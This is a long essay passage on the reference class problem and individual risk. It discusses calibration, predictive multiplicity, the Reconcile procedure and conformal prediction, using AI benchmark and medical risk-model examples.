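Hájek also objects that there may be no narrowest class with reliable statistics. In an example he takes from Venn, living on the island of Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, is deciding whether to go. He belongs to both classes, and neither is narrower, because neither contains the other. Hájek thinks it would be a mistake to call them equally narrow just because each adds one condition to "people who live in Madeira".

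The two rates may place no limit on the rate for people who belong to both classes. Suppose the records cover 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 people with tuberculosis, and 100 people belong to both groups. All 100 could be among the Englishmen whom Madeira helped, or all 100 could be among the tuberculosis patients whom it harmed. The rate for Englishmen with tuberculosis could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

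Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* gives a similar example. Alfred attends an event where the probability that an attendee didn't pay is 0.99. But he is also a former boy scout and a Canadian, and the probabilities for those groups are 0.1 and 0.33. Nobody has data on Canadian former scouts. Bolinger concludes that we can't say which credence is rational until we know which of these facts about Alfred is most relevant. Nothing in the evidence supports giving the three numbers equal weight, as averaging them to get 0.47 would do.

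Sometimes the counts behind the rates contain more information than the rates. Suppose 1,000 people attended and ten paid, including nine of the ten former scouts and two of the three Canadians. These counts match all three of Bolinger's probabilities. Since nine plus two is more than ten, at least one person who paid was both a former scout and a Canadian. If Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there, he must have paid. If instead 2,000 people attended and 20 paid, with the same counts for former scouts and Canadians, the three probabilities stay the same but Alfred may or may not have paid.

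As in the John Smith case, someone who sees only a model's published scores for legal questions and for Portuguese questions can usually infer little or nothing about how well it answers legal questions in Portuguese. The evaluators could find out from the individual results if the test contained enough questions of that kind.

### One problem or two

Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what John Smith's probability of survival really is, if it changes with how we describe him. Hájek thinks we can dissolve this problem by treating every probability as conditional. He takes conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually define it as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities.

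The model's answer then has a 0.95 probability of being correct given that the question comes from the population, and a 0.59 probability given that the question is an unusual one from that population. These probabilities don't contradict each other because they are conditional on different information, and no further fact makes one of them the answer's true probability.

Hájek concedes that people still face the epistemological problem of which of these conditional probabilities to use when forming a belief or making a decision. A user who accepts that both numbers are correct still has to decide whether to rely on the answer.

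A recent exchange about medicine concerned this second problem. In 2020 the philosopher Jonathan Fuller considered a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years. He argued that a doctor can't infer that any one patient has a 3% propensity to have one, because the risk of a heart attack or stroke varies from under 1% to over 50% between common groups of patients. He proposed treating an individual's risk as a credence, so that a doctor who knows only the population's rate can reasonably be 3% confident that a patient will have a heart attack in that time, and can adjust that figure using clinical judgement.

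Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this doesn't resolve the real difficulty. The doctor usually knows more than the population's rate. If the patient is also a diabetic, a smoker or an athlete, the doctor has several rates to choose from, and calling the result a credence doesn't help the doctor choose between them. Appealing to "clinical judgement" doesn't help either, unless somebody can explain how that judgement takes account of the evidence.

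Devanesan's hardest case is a patient who takes two drugs that researchers have tested only separately. Suppose the patient's risk is 10% without treatment, 6% with the first drug and 7% with the second. If each drug keeps its proportional effect, the risk with both is 10% × 0.6 × 0.7 = 4.2%. If the reductions add up, it is 3%. If the drugs cancel each other out, it is 10%, and side effects could raise it further. Devanesan concludes that the doctor cannot rationally adopt any credence without evidence about the interaction.

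Devanesan seems right about where the difficulty lies, but this conclusion is too strong. The doctor has to prescribe something, and he accepts that someone who must act needs a credence to act on. A safer conclusion is that the evidence doesn't determine a single number. The doctor could use a range of risks, and if the same prescription is best throughout the range, the missing evidence doesn't affect the decision. If the best prescription changes within the range, Devanesan suggests looking for a causal model, such as an account of how the two drugs act on the body, which could settle how they interact without a large group of patients who have taken both.

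### Homogeneous classes

A common principle in inductive reasoning, known as the requirement of total evidence, holds that people should use everything they know that bears on a question. Taken literally, it again leads to a class of one, since nobody else shares everything we know about John Smith. The philosopher Wesley Salmon avoided this by counting only facts that make a difference. Suppose we want to know whether a member of class A has property B. A further property C is statistically relevant if

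P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Salmon's rule is to divide the class by every property we know to be relevant and by no others. A class that we cannot divide further in this way is homogeneous, and Salmon recommends using the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. In the running example, whether a question is unusual is relevant, because the success rate falls from 95% to 59% for unusual questions. If the model does equally well on every day of the week, the day is irrelevant, and using only Tuesday's questions would discard most of the data without any benefit.

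Salmon recognised that a class can be homogeneous as far as we know without really being so. If a model is deterministic and the questions have settled answers, a class is really homogeneous only if its answers are all correct or all wrong. The user can't identify such classes without checking the answers, so the only classes useful to them are those that are homogeneous as far as they know.

It is hard to establish that a property is relevant, because small samples can make irrelevant properties look relevant. Suppose a model answers 100 unusual questions, 12 of which involve a table. It gets 5 of the 12 table questions right (42%) and 54 of the other 88 (61%). If tables made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of about 20 points or more roughly one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy on table questions runs from about 19% to 68%.

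The legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested in 2009 that we settle such matters as statisticians choose between models. He proposed the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates the model estimates, and L is the probability it gives to the results that occurred. A lower AIC is better. In the running example, a single rate for all thousand questions has an AIC of 399.0. Separate rates for routine and unusual questions lower it to 240.2. Adding a third rate, for unusual questions with tables, raises it slightly to 240.5, so under Cheng's method the user would ignore the table.

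With ten times as many test cases in the same proportions, however, the method would favour the third rate. The best class by this standard therefore depends on how much data the evaluators have, as well as on the question. That's acceptable for choosing an estimate, but it means the method doesn't identify which class the question really belongs in. It also compares only the groupings somebody has thought to try.

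A user could instead blend the rates. Suppose we count the 61% for unusual questions without tables as 20 extra results on table questions. The estimate for a table question is then (5 + 20 × 0.614)/32, or 54%. Counting it as only 5 results gives 47%, and counting it as 100 gives 59%. Blending avoids an all-or-nothing choice of class, but the user must still decide how similar the two kinds of question are.

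### Choosing between published scores

These choices already matter for comparing AI models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

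The order of two models can even reverse from one group of cases to another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra led by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer choosing between them has good reason to use the software figures, though both gaps are small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, two points higher than Lee's figure.

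For someone at Epoch about to give a model a task, the company's own tasks are a more relevant class than standard benchmark tasks. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and require models to gather context and use tools. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that standard benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on these benchmarks.

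But there are few such tasks. An October round of these tests had only 11, according to Mantell and Stewart. Suppose the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average gap over 11 tasks would then have a standard error of about 6 points, and a 95% interval would extend about 13 points in each direction. On those assumptions, a measured gap of 17 points could reflect a true gap anywhere from 4 to 30 points.

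The user also has to choose what counts as success. The averages of 65% and 82% measure how much of a grading rubric the models satisfied. Hong found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. So for a manager who wants to use a model's next report unchanged, the observed success rate is zero. That rate is uncertain too, since a model that succeeded 24% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing 11 tasks in a row.

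Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It gave the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and in 80% of more typical emergency cases. Generalist physicians were right in 36% of the hard cases when they could use reference materials, and in 47% of the emergency cases. The system therefore led by 47 points on the hard cases and 33 on the emergency cases.

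The results don't show that a system with 83% accuracy on very hard cases would do better on ordinary ones. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports 304 hard cases, so the margin of error on the 83% is about four points and the system may be equally accurate on both sets. A patient who visits a clinic with a persistent cough doesn't clearly belong to either set, because medical journals choose cases that are instructive and most people with a cough never go to an emergency department.

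The comparison with physicians also depends on a reference class. 박 reports that the technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, so the 36% for generalists may be the wrong figure for a patient who would otherwise see a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients. A real patient may describe symptoms less clearly than a written case does, and neither score accounts for that difference.

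### Whether a neural network can choose the class

In these examples a person has to pick the class. The philosopher Oliver Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes pick it better than conventional statistics. He treats each feature in the data as a condition that narrows the class. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which may be more than the number of training images. A conventional model that used all these features would tend to overfit, meaning that it would fit accidental details of the training images and do badly on new ones. If it used only a few features, it would leave out information that matters.

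Some deep networks seem to avoid this trade-off, since they fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. Buchholz explains this in two steps. Training keeps reducing the network's errors, so it should continue until the network has used every relevant feature. The training algorithm also tends to find solutions with small weights, which reduces or removes the influence of irrelevant features. If both steps work, the network uses all and only the relevant features, as Salmon's rule requires. The class is also narrow, because the network started with many features, and a large training set makes the statistics reliable.

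Buchholz limits the claim to predictions, such as what an image shows, and doesn't say that networks find the true probability of a single event. He also accepts that training can stop at a poor solution and that slight changes to an input can fool some networks.

The first step is doubtful even within those limits. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks still learned to fit the training data. No feature of a picture is relevant to a random label, so a perfect fit alone can't show that a network has found the relevant features. That evidence has to come from its success on new cases.

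That success is again an average over a population. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on words in the posts' headers. These words were relevant by Salmon's definition, since they changed the probability that a post was about atheism, but they might be useless on posts from elsewhere. A network can at best find a homogeneous class within the population its data came from, and the user has to judge whether the new case comes from that population.

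The network can make a prediction only by treating some different images as alike. Almost no two photographs match in all 10,000 pixels, so a class of exact matches would usually contain one image. It is therefore also misleading to say that the network uses a very narrow class. Treating different images as alike amounts to choosing a reference class. Good results on new images are a reason to think that this choice is often good, but they don't show that it is good for one particular image.

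Even if a network grouped its inputs perfectly, its user would still have to choose which group of cases to judge an output by. The network groups patients to predict who will have a heart attack, while a doctor wants to know how often predictions like this one are right. The doctor could check how often the network is right for all patients, for women over seventy, or for patients at this hospital. A second network could learn to predict the first one's mistakes, but its score would also be an average, and the doctor would still have to ask how far that average applied to this patient.

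Two networks with the same score may also group the same patient differently. Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argue that this matters less when models make predictions about many people, because frequent disagreements can be used to find and correct errors. But they accept that the problem remains for a single prediction.

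## Calibrated models that disagree about the same case

Looking for the right reference class means reasoning from a group to an individual. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid contrasts this with reasoning from individuals to groups, where a forecaster gives every individual a probability, by any method, and we check these probabilities against outcomes in groups. Nobody has to pick one right group, because we can test the same predictions on many. We also don't need to know anyone's true probability, since the test uses only predictions and outcomes.

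### Four grades of calibration

In Dawid's example, a forecaster announces every evening the probability that it will rain the next day. The weakest test is overall calibration, which requires the average announced probability to be close to the share of days on which it rains. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always announces 50% passes. So does a perfect forecaster, who announces 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one.

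Probability calibration makes the same comparison among days with the same forecast. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. This test is stricter, but both forecasters still pass.

Subset calibration tests forecasts on days chosen by a rule that ignores both the weather and the forecaster's information, such as every second day. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, a forecaster who always announces 50% fails this test, because every second day is wet.

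Information-based calibration requires the forecaster to be calibrated on every subset of days that we could select using only what the forecaster knew at the time. One such subset is the Tuesdays that followed two wet days.

These tests are fair to the forecaster because anyone with coherent probabilities must be certain of passing all of them in the long run, so if they fail, they were wrong about something they were certain of.

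The last test is so strict that it almost determines the forecasts. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass, the difference between their forecasts for day k, p_k − q_k, must approach 0 as k grows. Group outcomes therefore tightly constrain individual forecasts, even though we never chose a reference class.

### Risk depends on what the forecaster knows

However, this result concerns an infinite sequence of forecasts. A forecaster could change the predictions for any finite number of days and still pass, so the result doesn't determine the probability of rain tomorrow. Nor can any system that works from past weather guarantee information-based calibration whatever the weather does next. Dawid concludes that the values this approach picks out are typically not computable.

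Calibrated forecasts depend on what the forecaster knows. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2014) discusses a score that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Of 608 offenders, 192 (31.6%) committed another violent act, and the share of reoffenders rose from 0% in the lowest category to 100% in the highest. If a forecaster knows only that a man belongs to this population, the right forecast is the overall rate. If they also know his category, the right forecast is the rate for that category.

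These forecasts don't conflict, because a group's risk is the average of its members' risks. In Dawid's account, a better informed forecaster may give many different probabilities to the cases that a less informed one puts at 40%, but those probabilities will average 40%. This holds even if a forecaster with complete information could predict every outcome with certainty.

Calibration is harder to achieve with more detailed information, much as rates are harder to estimate for narrower reference classes. Dawid therefore accepts that a forecaster may choose only a few simple characteristics to use.

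### Two calibrated models with different answers

Suppose 1,000 patients leave a hospital and 500 of them return within a year. A model that gives every patient a 0.5 probability of returning is calibrated. Another model, based on past admissions, predicts 0.9 for 500 patients, of whom 450 return, and 0.1 for the other 500, of whom 50 return. It is also calibrated, but its prediction for every patient differs from the first model's by 0.4.

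This disagreement is easy to settle because the admissions model is more accurate. Its average squared error (Brier score) is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the model that predicts 0.5 for everyone. If each patient has a true probability of returning, predicting it would give the lowest expected Brier score, so a model that reliably scores worse than another can't be predicting the true probabilities.

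Suppose a third model uses blood tests. It also predicts 0.9 for 500 patients and 0.1 for 500, but not for the same patients.

| Number of patients | Admissions model | Blood-test model | Number who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The blood-test model gives 500 patients a 0.9 chance of returning, and 450 of them do, so it is calibrated and has the same Brier score as the admissions model. Yet for 200 patients, one model predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1. A doctor treating one of these patients can't use calibration or overall accuracy to choose between the two predictions.

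### How much real models disagree

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews many such disagreements in medicine. In 1995 Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of the risk of death to 11,320 intensive-care patients. The models were similarly calibrated and about equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived. Their average predictions differed by only one percentage point, but their predictions for the same patient differed by 10 to 20 points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and they had only three in common.

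Stern argues that such disagreement is unavoidable because there are many equally good ways to divide a population by risk. Suppose three of six patients will have a heart attack. A method puts three patients in a high-risk group, where two have heart attacks, and three in a low-risk group, where one does. There are nine ways to do this, all equally accurate, and every patient is in the high-risk group in some of them and the low-risk group in others.

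Stern takes this as a reason to doubt that patients have a single true risk. But the example also shows that combining models can reveal more than choosing one of them. Each patient who will have a heart attack is in the high-risk group in six of the nine divisions, and each of the others in only three, so averaging the nine risk estimates would perfectly separate the patients who will have a heart attack from those who won't. However, nobody could list those nine divisions without already knowing the outcomes.

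Computer scientists call this problem "predictive multiplicity", a term Marx, Calmon and Ustun used in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). It arises when models with nearly the same accuracy make conflicting predictions about the same person. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) describes their two measures, ambiguity and discrepancy. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if one competitor replaced the best model, and ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competitor. If three competitors each reverse the decisions for a different 5% of people, the discrepancy is 5% but the ambiguity is 15%.

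Comparing only yes-or-no decisions can hide large differences in models' risk estimates. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models make the same decisions for everyone, but one estimates a particular person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020), Li and colleagues compared 19 models' predictions of cardiovascular disease for 3.6 million patients in England. All of the models did well enough at the population level, according to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*. But patients with a risk of about 10% on QRISK, a conventional calculator, had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% under one machine-learning model and 2.4% to 7.2% under another. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would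 fall below that threshold with machine learning, according to the University of Manchester's *Revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients*. In BMJ's *Further scrutiny needed before they are used to make clinical decisions* (2020), the researchers warn that an arbitrary change of modelling technique could therefore change a patient's treatment.

A correctable mistake probably explains part of this gap. Some patients leave their practice before a study ends, and the records don't show whether they later fell ill. Many machine-learning methods can't account for these missing outcomes, so they underestimate risk. Both ranges that Health Exec reports are entirely below 9.5%, so if the calculator is right about these patients on average, the other two models are wrong about them as a group.

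Guidelines recommend aspirin for people at high risk of heart disease but not for those at low risk. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three validated risk scores. For at least 60% of the people who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

More recent work has found large gaps even between the predictions of models of the same type. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) report in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that gaps of 20 to 40 points are common between near-optimal models of credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis. They also predicted incomes in the four largest US states, training some models on one year of data and others on four years. The number of years hardly affected accuracy, but it changed about 10% of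 the predictions by at least 10 points.

### Multicalibration

A stricter form of calibration can rule out some of these models. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated at once on every group in a chosen collection. In one version of the definition, every group S in the collection must satisfy

|average prediction in S − share of S with the outcome| ≤ ε

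Here ε is a small permitted error. The groups can overlap, and the predictions can define them, as in "women over seventy to whom the model gives a risk of 0.2". This resembles Dawid's information-based calibration, but it covers only the chosen groups, so we can test it with limited data.

To build such a model, we look for a group in which the average prediction is wrong and shift all the predictions in that group by the average error. Each shift lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group gets smaller, so the method can't be used for groups of one.

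A multicalibrated model can be calibrated for many reference classes at once, but other models may be too. If each row of the hospital table has equal numbers of men and women, and they are equally likely to return, then the admissions model and the blood-test model are both calibrated for men and for women, even though they disagree about the same 200 patients.

### Using disagreement to correct the models

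Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the disagreement itself to find the groups that need checking. Their procedure, called Reconcile, starts with two models and two settings: ε is the largest gap between predictions that still counts as agreement, and α is the share of cases at which disagreement becomes too common. It works as follows:

1. Find every case on which the predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if these make up less than a share α of all cases.
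2. Separate the cases on which the first model's prediction is higher from those on which the second's is higher.
3. In each of these two groups, compare each model's average prediction with the share of cases that had the outcome.
4. Find the largest error, measured as the group's share of all cases times the square of the average error. Shift that model's predictions in that group by the average error.
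5. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

In the hospital example, with ε and α both at 0.05, the models disagree about two groups of 100 patients each. In the first group, the admissions model predicts 0.9, the blood-test model predicts 0.1, and half of the patients return. Both models are therefore wrong by 0.4 on average, and the same is true in the second group. Ignoring a small rounding step, four corrections, two per model, bring both models to 0.5 for all 200 patients, so they now agree about everyone. Each correction lowers a model's Brier score by 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016, so both models become more accurate, with their scores falling from 0.09 to 0.058.

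This works for any two models that disagree often enough. If they disagree on a share α of cases, at least one of the two groups in step 2 contains a share α/2. The models' average predictions in that group are more than ε apart, so the true rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

Rounding can reduce this to αε²/16. Since Brier scores can't go below zero, the number of rounds T is limited by the scores B₁ and B₂ that the models start with:

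T ≤ (B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²)

If two people accept the same data but their models disagree about many cases, they can therefore improve at least one of the models. Roth and colleagues explain that predictive multiplicity persists in practice because developers usually search within one type of model, such as decision trees of limited depth, and the corrected models may not belong to that type.

Roth and Tolbert give an example with two models whose Brier scores are at most 0.1. They estimate that it would take about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 samples for the models to agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. A modern computer could run this in seconds.

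These estimates leave out constant factors. The formula above allows up to 25,600 rounds at the same settings, which is still practical. The data requirement grows much more. The 34,000-sample estimate relies on an efficient way of reusing data, while the explicit guarantee in the 2023 paper requires about a billion samples just to limit disagreement to 10% of cases. The samples also have to be new, since the models may fit their training data too closely.

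These are worst-case limits, and the procedure seems to work much faster on real data. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested it on five datasets, including records of rearrests, credit and income. They built pairs of similarly accurate models that disagreed, and Reconcile quickly made their predictions almost identical. They also applied it to larger sets of models, two at a time. If one model in a set was accurate for a sufficiently large minority group, the combined model kept that accuracy even when the others did badly on that group. Averaging the models' predictions doesn't guarantee this.

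### One named case

Two models that agree on 95% of cases may still disagree about a particular patient. Roth and colleagues show how the guarantee weakens for smaller groups. If a group E makes up a share μ(E) of the population, and p₁(E) and p₂(E) are the two models' average predictions for it, then after reconciliation

|p₁(E) − p₂(E)| ≤ α/μ(E) + ε

With α and ε at 0.05, the averages for the whole population can differ by at most 0.10. For a tenth of the population, the limit is 0.55. For a group containing one patient in a thousand, it is 50.05, which has no effect because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

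The philosopher Konstantin Genin raised this problem with the researchers, who discuss it by asking why an imaginary man called Kasey should be satisfied if the models agree about 99% of people but not about him. They reply that few people are in his position, so a panel of experts could examine each of these cases. They suggest that the decision-maker could instead use whichever prediction is more favourable to him.

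This policy is sensible, and we can follow it by running both models on Kasey's case and comparing their predictions. But if the models agree, their shared prediction could still be wrong. The reconciled hospital models both predict 0.9 for 400 patients, though all of them return. Reconcile doesn't correct this because it stops once the models agree. Two copies of the model that predicts 0.5 for everyone would agree from the start, so Reconcile would leave them unchanged.

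A third model might reveal these errors. Roth and colleagues show that a single reserved dataset is enough to test a model against a very large number of challengers. Each successful challenge improves the model, but the process may still end well short of the truth.

More data on outcomes can't always reveal the true probability for a single case either, just as more test cases can't always show how a model's success rate varies from case to case. In another example from Roth and colleagues, forecasters know only the date. Their records would look the same whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or rain was certain on a random half of days and impossible on the rest. Two forecasters could therefore agree on 50% for tomorrow while the true probability was 0 or 1.

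### What the procedure takes for granted

Höltgen and Williamson object that Reconcile settles part of the reference class problem in advance. Before it starts, somebody must decide how to describe each person, for example by age, income and past convictions. The procedure assumes that each description has a true probability, which may be 0 or 1, and that the data are random draws from a fixed distribution over descriptions and outcomes.

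They also point out that this assumes sampling with replacement, so the same person could be drawn again. In practice, we use data about some people to predict outcomes for others, and if the descriptions are very detailed, almost no one we meet will match a description we have seen before. If only three people ever match a profile and two of them default on loans, it would be odd to insist that the true probability of default for that profile is 2/3.

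Roth and colleagues anticipate a related worry, that a description may leave out something important about a person. They answer that we can add what's missing, since the amount of data required doesn't depend on how detailed the descriptions are, even if they record the position of every molecule in someone's body. This is mathematically correct because the procedure estimates averages only over large groups, but that is also why adding detail doesn't give us evidence about what is special to one person.

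The theorem still holds, but the objection limits who has to accept its conclusion. Reconcile leads to agreement between people who accept the same data as a fair sample of the cases they care about. In the income example, people could reasonably disagree about whether to use one year of data or four. Reconcile doesn't settle that choice, which alone changed about a tenth of the predictions by at least 10 points.

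### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone, because every person belongs to many groups. Many writers on fairness in AI value calibration because they think it does guarantee this. In their view, if a risk score is calibrated for both black and white people, a judge can read a score of 8 the same way whatever the person's race.

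In her example, an algorithm gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a score of 8. Among people with that score, the algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex.

| Group to which Emily belongs | Share with the outcome among people who score 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Calibration by race suggests that Emily's risk is 80%, but it gives no reason to treat race as the right reference class for her. If we already knew the right class for each person, we could look up its rate and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

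Multicalibration reduces the problem by requiring calibration within more groups. But Hu argues that it can give scores the same meaning for everyone only if those groups include the right reference class for each person. She also shows that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated on every possible group, because the cases an imperfect predictor gets wrong could always be made into a group.

That last argument sets a very high standard. Nobody can identify the group of mistaken predictions in advance, so a user could never have based a decision on it, which is why information-based calibration leaves such groups out. The person reading Emily's score, however, may know her age and sex. With enough data on white women aged 20, 70% would be a better estimate than 80%, but someone who knew only that the scores were calibrated by race would have no reason to look for a better estimate.

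## What conformal prediction guarantees, and for which average

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. For example, a doctor might receive "pneumonia or bronchitis" instead of "pneumonia", from a method whose sets contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time. This guarantee is a theorem that holds for any model, however inaccurate, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the cases used to set the method's threshold. But the 95% is an average, and statisticians have worked out in some detail how far it can be narrowed towards a single case.

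### From scores to a set of answers

In split conformal prediction, a common version of the method, developers divide their data in two. They train a model on one part and use the other part, the calibration cases, to set a threshold. Suppose the model gives a probability to each of ten possible diagnoses, the developers have 999 calibration cases with known diagnoses, and they want 95% coverage. They proceed as follows:

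1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly, according to the model. Here the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to diagnosis y.
2. Compute the score of the correct diagnosis in each of the 999 calibration cases.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the 950th. Call it q.
4. For a new patient x, return every diagnosis y for which s(x, y) is no higher than q.

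If q is 0.92, the set contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 8%. If the model gives a patient 70% for pneumonia, 15% for bronchitis, 9% for asthma and less than 8% for everything else, the set contains the first three diagnoses. If it gives 97% for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. When the answer is a number, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the truth. If the 950th smallest error in predicting a change in blood pressure is 6 points, every patient's range is the model's prediction plus or minus 6 points.

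The position in the list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the permitted rate of misses. With 999 cases and α = 0.05, the position is 950. With the same α and fewer than 19 cases, the position would be beyond the end of the list, so the method has to return every possible answer.

The guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score gives uselessly large sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the "single most important decision" in using the method. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove that the sets are smallest on average when each answer's score is the inverse of its true probability (or density) given the input, but nobody knows that probability.

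### Why the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time

The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, although we can't compute it without knowing the diagnosis. If the new case is exchangeable with the 999 old ones, then the thousand scores are exchangeable too. Assume that no two are equal. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the thousand, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is no higher than q exactly when it ranks 950th or lower, so

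P(the set contains the correct answer) = P(rank ≤ 950) = 950/1,000 = 95%

Without ties, coverage for any n lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage.

The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality. But the developers must fix the score before they look at the calibration cases. If they use those cases to pick the more accurate of two models and again to set the threshold, the guarantee no longer holds. A user who sees only the finished product usually can't check whether the developers reused the cases this way.

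A better algorithm could not provide a fundamentally different guarantee under the same assumption, because every method with 95% coverage for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction. Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof of this known result.

### Which cases the 95% averages over

Statisticians call the rate that the ranking argument guarantees marginal coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

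Here X is the new input, Y is its correct answer and C(X) is the set. The probability averages over all the inputs that might come next. Coverage of 99% on routine cases and 59% on unusual ones satisfies the guarantee because these rates average 95%, like the success rates in the running example.

This pattern could easily arise. Suppose a model predicts a number, and its errors follow a bell curve that is slightly more than three times as wide for unusual cases as for routine ones. If every case gets an interval of the same width, chosen to give 95% coverage overall, the intervals cover about 99% of routine cases and 59% of unusual ones.

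*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Marginal coverage allows the doctor to be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the predictions for older patients are right often enough to keep overall coverage at the promised level. With 95% coverage, this could happen to any group that is no more than 5% of patients.

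A small set isn't necessarily reliable either. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain a single diagnosis, which is correct in 360 cases. Of the 600 larger sets, 590 include the correct diagnosis. Overall coverage is 95%, but a doctor who sees a single diagnosis should expect it to be right only 90% of the time.

Marginal coverage also averages over all the calibration samples the developers could have drawn, but they have only one, and the threshold it gives may be slightly too low or too high for all future patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the cases are independent draws from one population and there are no ties, the coverage from a random calibration sample of 999 follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Coverage will usually be between 93.6% and 96.3%, a range about as wide as the error bar on an evaluation score from 1,000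 cases. Developers can allow for an unlucky sample by raising the threshold slightly. If they use the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future sets will contain the right answer. This stronger claim requires more than exchangeability.

Someone with one particular input x wants the coverage for that input:

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

Statisticians call this conditional coverage. In the blood-pressure example, it would make the doctor's statement 95% reliable for every patient, whatever their age, history and symptoms.

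When a question has only one right answer, its conditional coverage depends only on the calibration sample, and with 999 cases the threshold hardly varies from sample to sample. Suppose the right answer to a question scores higher than 97% of the correct answers in the population. The set includes it only if fewer than 950 of the 999 calibration scores lie below it. The expected number is 969, so this happens in less than one in a thousand samples. If the right answer scores higher than only 93% of the others, the set includes it in more than 99% of samples. For most such questions, split conformal prediction therefore almost always produces a set that includes the right answer, but for about 5% of them it almost never does.

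Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, define a still stricter rate that holds both the input and the calibration data fixed, so only the unknown outcome can vary. When the answer is already fixed, this rate is 0 or 1, because the prediction set either contains the answer or doesn't.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

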